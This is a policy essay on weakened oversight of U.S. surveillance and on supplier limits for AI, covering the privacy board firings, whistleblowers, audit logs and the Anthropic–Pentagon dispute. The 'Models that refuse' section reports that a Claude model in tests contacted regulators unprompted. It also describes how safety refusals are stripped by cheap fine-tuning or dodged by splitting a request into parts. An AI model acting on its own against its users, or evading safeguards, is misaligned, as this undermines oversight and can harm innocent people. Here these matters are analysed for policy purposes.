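In January 2025 the White House pressed the privacy board's three Democrats to resign, and President Trump removed them when they did not. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had removed them illegally. Walton warned that unlimited power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee," according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On July 1, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his ruling (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the two Democrats.

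The appeals court then paused the case because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress can no longer protect members of agencies "that exercise executive power" from being fired at will.

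The privacy board arguably exercises no such power, since it writes no rules and prosecutes nobody, and that is a good argument for treating it differently. But its statute does not specify when a president may remove a member, so a court could rule for Trump without deciding the constitutional question. The case was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reports that on November 17 an appeals panel considered the removal of members of two boards, one of which was apparently the privacy board.

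The board needs three members to conduct formal business. It also lacked them in Trump's first term, as The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes. Williams has defended the board's recent work by pointing out that in October 2024, when it still had enough members, it agreed that its professional staff could keep publishing reports as long as one member remained.

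The staff did so in April 2026 with PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). They found the program valuable and said the agencies were following the rules better, but worried that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too seldom. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics at the ACLU and elsewhere who dismissed the report as one member's view. The staff may be right about the facts, but a board with one member can't produce a dissent. When the full board split three to two over the phone records in 2014 and over warrants in 2023, readers could compare the majority's reasons with the dissenters'.

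Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, according to American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025) lists the Defense Department's inspector general among them. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone, because he could give the notice and fire them again.

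In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also cut the office that independently tests weapons and reports the results to Congress from 94 people to 46, saying this would remove duplication. That office would be well placed to check whether an AI system was as accurate as its buyers claimed. In September he told commanders that he was overhauling the inspector general process and that there would be "no more anonymous complaints." Commanders have a fair grievance when careless accusations stall an officer's career for months, but people reporting illegal surveillance have especially strong reasons to stay anonymous.

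The inspector general's office can still publish findings that embarrass the secretary. In December 2025, under an acting head, it reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike in Yemen from his personal phone. The inquiry began after officials accidentally added a journalist to the group chat he used, and the journalist published the story.

### Insiders who spoke

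Insiders exposed both the Army's program and the NSA's. In 2004 Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called *The New York Times* about the warrantless wiretapping. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought a civil liberties group documents showing how the company had diverted internet traffic to a secret room. Then Snowden copied the NSA's own documents. The main exception is the telegram program, much of which the Church Committee's staff uncovered themselves, although newspapers pushed the NSA to cooperate.

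People who spoke out usually faced retaliation. Common Dreams reports that Pentagon investigators looked for errors in Pyle's articles and, after finding none, claimed that he had fathered illegitimate children. The White House put him on Nixon's enemies list, and the tax authorities audited him and found that he had overpaid by $154. Pyle and Ralph Stein, the former Army analyst, interviewed 125 agents, most of whom would talk only if promised anonymity.

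Official channels for complaints have a mixed record. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take an urgent concern to Congress through their inspector general, but it did not protect them from retaliation. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took concerns, including some about the agency's surveillance of Americans, to investigators at the Defense Department and in Congress. Prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept. Their case collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a computer. In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden was not a whistleblower because he had taken many documents that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. In 2013, the presidential order that protected intelligence employees from retaliation did not cover contractors like him.

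Later laws extended some protection to contractors. Most other federal employees can complain to the Office of Special Counsel and to a board that hears appeals. Government Executive (2025) reported that Trump removed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in early 2025 and tried to fire Cathy Harris, a member of the appeals board whose term ran until 2028.

### When the work needs fewer people

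The Army needed more than 1,000 agents for its surveillance, and any of them could have refused to take part or told a reporter. If software reads the records, far fewer people need to know about the surveillance. Anthropic makes this argument more generally in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, warning that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands."

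The number of people who work on a secret program could greatly affect the chance that outsiders learn about it. Suppose that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of telling outsiders.

| People who know | Chance of disclosure in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 78% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

The rate is invented, and people do not decide independently whether to speak, since one person who does can encourage others. But the history fits the pattern. The Army's program lasted five years before Pyle exposed it. The NSA's telegram program, which few people fully understood, lasted 30 years.

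One reason the loss might be smaller than this suggests is that people who took part seldom refused. The officials who stopped or restricted a program were more often lawyers and senior appointees, such as the CIA general counsel who withdrew from monitoring drug dealers' calls and James Comey in 2004. An AI system does not replace these officials, but their superiors can. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks.

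Second, one insider can now reveal much more. O'Brien could describe his own office, while Snowden could copy files from across the NSA. An AI system would also need engineers, contract officers and data suppliers, so 20 people may be too few. But most of them would know little about how analysts used it. An engineer who keeps a model running might never learn that an analyst had asked who was organizing a protest, whereas the agent who sat in the Philadelphia church knew that the Army was watching a peaceful meeting.

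### Query logs and AI auditors

Software can record everything an analyst asks, which no supervisor could do for the Army's agents. There is good evidence that such records help. The FBI can count its searches for Americans each year because its systems log them. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade. In one, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the first day of access, and an audit caught it within four days.

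Other cases show the limits of oversight. Another of the 12 employees listened to foreign women's calls for about five years, and the NSA found out only because one of the women became suspicious. The FBI's filtering tool let agents examine Americans' messages without adding to the official count. After Snowden left, investigators could not establish everything he had taken. TALON's database could not show its operators which entries were due for review.

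A log of an AI system would also need to record more than the analyst's question. Ervin's staff could not read the Fort Holabird printouts properly without the code books. Similarly, an auditor trying to learn why a model had named someone would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the records it had read and its answer. If the agency replaced the model every few months and kept no old copies, nobody could repeat the search. Congress could require agencies to preserve all of this and automatically send a copy to the FISA court or the intelligence committees, so that no agency could destroy the only copy.

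Logs also put whistleblowers at risk, because they help agencies find out who talked. In 2017 the NSA checked who had printed a classified report that a news site had obtained. Six people had, and one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Better logs would probably have exposed the soldier who helped Ervin's staff. Congress could forbid agencies to search their logs for people who had gone to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but the rule would be hard to enforce.

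Somebody also has to read the logs, and AI could help the watchdogs do it. The auditors who examined national security letters had time for 77 files. If each of the FBI's 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025 came with a 500-word explanation, an LLM could read them all for 50 cents to $5, at the prices used earlier for reading the whole population's records. Reading explanations of the same length for all 349,823 foreign targets would cost $23 to $233. The model could look for copied wording or for searches that clustered around a protest, and people could examine the worst cases.

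The best evidence that AI can audit searches comes from financial auditing. The Treasury Department said that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. But an auditor may never learn whether a search was justified, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a check was fake. A model would probably be good at spotting missing or repeated reasons and much worse at spotting a plausible lie. If an agency used the same model for searching and auditing, the model would also be likely to repeat its own errors instead of catching them.

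The auditors' independence matters more than their software. A watchdog with one member could have an excellent tool and decide not to use it. Since the 2026 ruling on presidential removals, Congress would do better to assign the audits to its own Government Accountability Office, whose head a president cannot fire. The office, then under another name, examined the FBI's domestic investigations around the time of the Church Committee. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits to limit who sees their secrets. That concern is reasonable, but Congress could address it by having a small team of cleared auditors work inside the agencies' buildings.

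### Models that refuse

If software replaces the agents, developers could train it to refuse unlawful work, just as the agents could have refused. A model could refuse more consistently than people do, because it has no career to protect and every copy behaves much the same. Developers already train models to refuse many harmful requests. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes did more than refuse. When testers gave it email access, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of faked drug trials, it wrote to regulators without being asked.

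Whoever controls an AI model can usually remove its refusals. In 2023 researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A military with its own copy of a model could do the same. An analyst could also avoid refusals by splitting the work into smaller requests. A request for the phones that were at four addresses on four evenings looks like ordinary police work, and it might not reveal that a tenants' group met at those addresses.

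The military also has a serious objection, which is that a model often can't tell whether an order is lawful, since the answer may depend on facts or legal opinions it has not seen. A court-martial can hear a soldier's reasons for refusing an order and decide whether the soldier was right, but a commander whose software refuses in an emergency has no such procedure, even though the commander may be the one obeying the law. Anthropic's test shows the same problem, because a model that decides on its own to write to regulators will sometimes accuse innocent people.

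A narrower design would avoid much of this. The model could refuse a short list of requests, such as ranking Americans by their politics, until an official outside the analyst's chain of command had approved a written reason, so it would not have to judge whether an order was lawful. It would then send the request and the reason to an inspector general. The software would have to check each series of questions together, in case an analyst had split a restricted request into parts. The design would fail if the person who wanted the ranking could retrain the model or dismiss the inspector general, so Congress would have to forbid such retraining and find a reviewer whom a president could not remove.

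## Can the companies that supply the technology set limits?

A developer that distrusts a customer can train its model to refuse requests, write limits into the contract or decline to sell. Large-scale surveillance has nearly always needed private companies, because they carry the messages, hold the records and now make the software, so they could limit it by refusing to cooperate. But the telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages for 30 years, relying on assurances from a few officials.

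### The phone companies after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, two phone companies contacted the NSA and offered to help, according to a 2009 draft report by the agency's inspector general that Snowden later leaked. Three companies eventually gave the NSA access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. Officials regularly sent the companies letters stating that the president had authorized the program and that the attorney general had found it lawful. The Senate Intelligence Committee found one letter that cited the president's own counsel instead of the attorney general. It probably dates from the spring of 2004, when the Justice Department refused to sign off on the program. No company is publicly known to have stopped helping because of it.

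In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that one company, Qwest, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. Qwest served about 14 million customers in western states. Its lawyers asked the NSA to go to the FISA court. The agency reportedly declined because the court might not agree, and suggested that Qwest might lose classified work. Joseph Nacchio, who ran Qwest at the time, later claimed while fighting insider trading charges that the government had withheld contracts in response. He went to prison for insider trading, and no court decided whether his claim was true.

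Other phone companies faced about 40 lawsuits over their help. In July 2008, in the law that created Section 702, Congress required judges to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified, with enough evidence, that the company had not helped, or that the president had authorized the program and the company had been assured in writing that it was legal. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against an amendment to remove this immunity. A federal judge dismissed the suits in 2009 without deciding whether the surveillance had been lawful.

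Supporters of immunity argued, fairly, that a company cannot check a secret legal opinion and that the government's secrecy made it hard for the companies to defend themselves. But by granting immunity, Congress also changed what a sensible company lawyer would advise the next time. In 1947 Forrestal could promise the telegraph executives only that his own administration would not prosecute them. After 2008, a lawyer could reasonably conclude that a letter from the government was enough and that Qwest had gained nothing by insisting on a court order.

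In 2007 Yahoo refused orders to hand over foreign users' messages under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and the dispute went to the FISA court. The government threatened fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008. But the judges let Yahoo argue that the orders violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, and they ruled on that argument. The customers could not have made that argument themselves because they did not know about the orders.

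### Anthropic's two exceptions

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

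That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk," which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

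Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was the government's power to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. He also noted that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

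More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who described Anthropic as hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

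### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in both a federal trial court in San Francisco and a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026, by 2–1 |
| Law | A 2010 law on military systems | A 2018 law on government technology purchases |
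| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | No, because it cannot reach a model once the military has it | Yes, through the way it trains each new version |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are illegal | The designation under the 2018 law stands |

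In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped government users from getting what they asked for, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would follow instructions. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive.

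Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate" point to deliberate and deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Her reading is probably the better one, because a company that writes a limit into its contract has not hidden it. The majority's worry about limits trained into the model is more serious, because a buyer cannot see them. But Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and that nobody had explained why those tests would miss a problem. The best-documented refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

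On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Vincent, 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, filed a brief supporting the request a week later. They argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favor. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

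### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes." Its surveillance clauses mostly required the Pentagon to follow existing law and its own directives, and added a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics objected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On March 2 the two sides added new terms, which appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

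OpenAI's new terms bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking Americans through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." This is a gain, because no statute or court has clearly forbidden the military to buy such data. An Army unit would almost certainly break the contract if it ran a broker's records on the whole population through an OpenAI model to score people on how likely they were to protest. On paper, OpenAI obtained much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance.

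The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the limit. If an analyst asks a model to find foreign agents in location records covering 50 million Americans, the model reads all the records, but the analyst can say that the Americans were not the target. The NSA defended its watch list in much the same way in the 1970s. Tech Policy Press asks how the wording would apply to incidental collection in large datasets, and the published terms do not make this clear.

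Limiting the government to "lawful" uses is a weaker restriction than it looks, because the government's own lawyers usually decide which uses are lawful. A supplier bound to allow every lawful use would have had no ground to object to Stellar Wind, because a Justice Department lawyer had secretly found it lawful. The new terms begin "Consistent with applicable laws," so a government lawyer could argue that they forbid only what the law already forbids. The sentence on purchased data makes that argument harder to make but does not rule it out.

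OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the clauses it has published give a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons, not for Executive Order 12333 or the "applicable" Pentagon directives on intelligence. A future administration could argue that the versions then in force apply. The terms also do not cover foreign students and other visitors, who are not U.S. persons.

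OpenAI adds that the Pentagon has promised not to let intelligence agencies "like the NSA" use the service without a new agreement. It is unclear whether that promise covers Army intelligence units, which carried out the surveillance of the 1960s.

### Eight suppliers instead of one

If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks have accepted any lawful use of it. The contracts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how many have a clause like OpenAI's on purchased data.

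By September 10, Michael said, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and it planned to move the rest by the end of that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because any developer may fall behind. That is a sound reason to have several suppliers, but it also means that one supplier's refusal no longer prevents the use it objects to. If eight companies decided independently and each were 90 percent likely to refuse some use of its model, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight refused. Real companies also watch each other, as ITT did in 1945 when it gave in rather than be the only telegraph company holding out.

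Qwest's refusal protected its customers because only Qwest had their records. A model developer usually has no records to withhold, and its refusal protects people only if no other model can do the job. The government also has not entirely stopped using Anthropic's models. Lin cited news reports that in April the NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court.

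### Noticing a breach, and what happens next

Anthropic had almost no way to learn whether the Pentagon was following the company's terms. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the military's questions and cannot change a model or shut it off after delivering it. Software in the government version of Claude gives each request a risk score that Anthropic cannot see. The company would have had to rely on the Pentagon's honesty or on someone telling it about a breach.

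Even asking how the military had used its technology was risky for Anthropic. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, the company reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael cited such a question as one reason for the designation, although Amodei had by then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

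OpenAI kept more control by running its models only in the cloud, where it operates its own filters, and by having engineers with security clearances work alongside the military's staff. This arrangement is better for catching a crude breach, such as a request to rank Americans by their politics, but it would do less against an analyst who split the work into ordinary-looking requests. An engineer who noticed a pattern could tell colleagues with the right clearance, but might commit a crime by telling a reporter. The Intercept (2026) argues that outsiders therefore have to take the company's assurances on trust.

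If OpenAI did find a breach, its stated remedy is to end the contract. That would not delete the lists an analyst had already made, and the people on them would not find out. They are not parties to the contract and almost certainly could not sue to enforce it. OpenAI itself might not get a ruling, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that judges may leave a defense contract dispute unresolved if deciding it would expose state secrets.

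Ending the contract could also hurt the company. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the law depends on whether a supplier might deny the military the use of its product, and a company that cut off service would be doing that, even over a real breach. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. A smaller supplier would probably accept the military's demands.

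### Who should decide

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, summarized the Pentagon's view when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the designation. He wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," MeriTalk reports. The best argument for this view is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A supplier's conscience also will not always favor civil liberties. In 1957, a company that opposed desegregation could have refused on the same principle to supply the troops enforcing it in Little Rock.

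The Pentagon also objects on practical grounds that "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so someone would have to decide during an operation whether a particular search counted. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic expected the department to call it for permission whenever the department needed an exception. Anthropic denies wanting any part in operational decisions and describes its bans as limits on broad types of use.

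Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department has no interest in it, according to DW. If so, a ban would seem to restrict the Pentagon little. But the two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", as Fortune (2026) suggests, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about surveillance that the Pentagon could consider legal. Anthropic also argued from its knowledge of its own product, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. That is a reason for a manufacturer to limit a use even if the law allows it.

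The Pentagon is right that companies should not have the final say over national defense, but neither should its lawyers. Congress, which is also elected, has never decided whether the military may analyze purchased records on the whole population. Without such a decision, a company that declines to sell its technology for that purpose overrules nobody, since the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. Lin similarly held that the department may choose its suppliers but may not punish one for criticizing it. Just Security also argues that judges should defer to the military's choice of tools, but not to a penalty meant to keep other companies from dealing with a supplier.

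Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed his company's revised terms but said that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies" (quoted in TechRadar).

### Limits that would bind every supplier

Congress could turn OpenAI's clause on purchased data into a statute. It would then apply to all eight companies, to software the military builds itself and to models it downloads, and the Pentagon could not drop it from the next contract. Congress should leave out the word "intentionally" and restrict what the military does, regardless of intent. For instance, the statute could forbid the military to run a model over records on more than a set number of Americans without a court's approval. Intelligence officials would object that searches for foreign spies often have to cover large datasets, but a judge could approve those searches one dataset at a time.

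Congress could make a smaller change to protect companies that refuse openly, by amending the 2018 law so that a limit stated in a contract never counts as manipulation. The Pentagon could still reject the supplier, but could not label it a security threat for setting that limit. It could still act against a company that hid a restriction inside a model, the danger that worried the D.C. Circuit.

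Suppliers also need somewhere to take a suspected breach. Yahoo could object because the government had sent it orders and the secret FISA court could hear the dispute. Congress could let AI companies take suspected breaches to the same court, represented by lawyers with security clearances, and let a judge see the logs. Congress would also have to bar companies from waiving this right, because otherwise the Pentagon could favor suppliers that had given it up.
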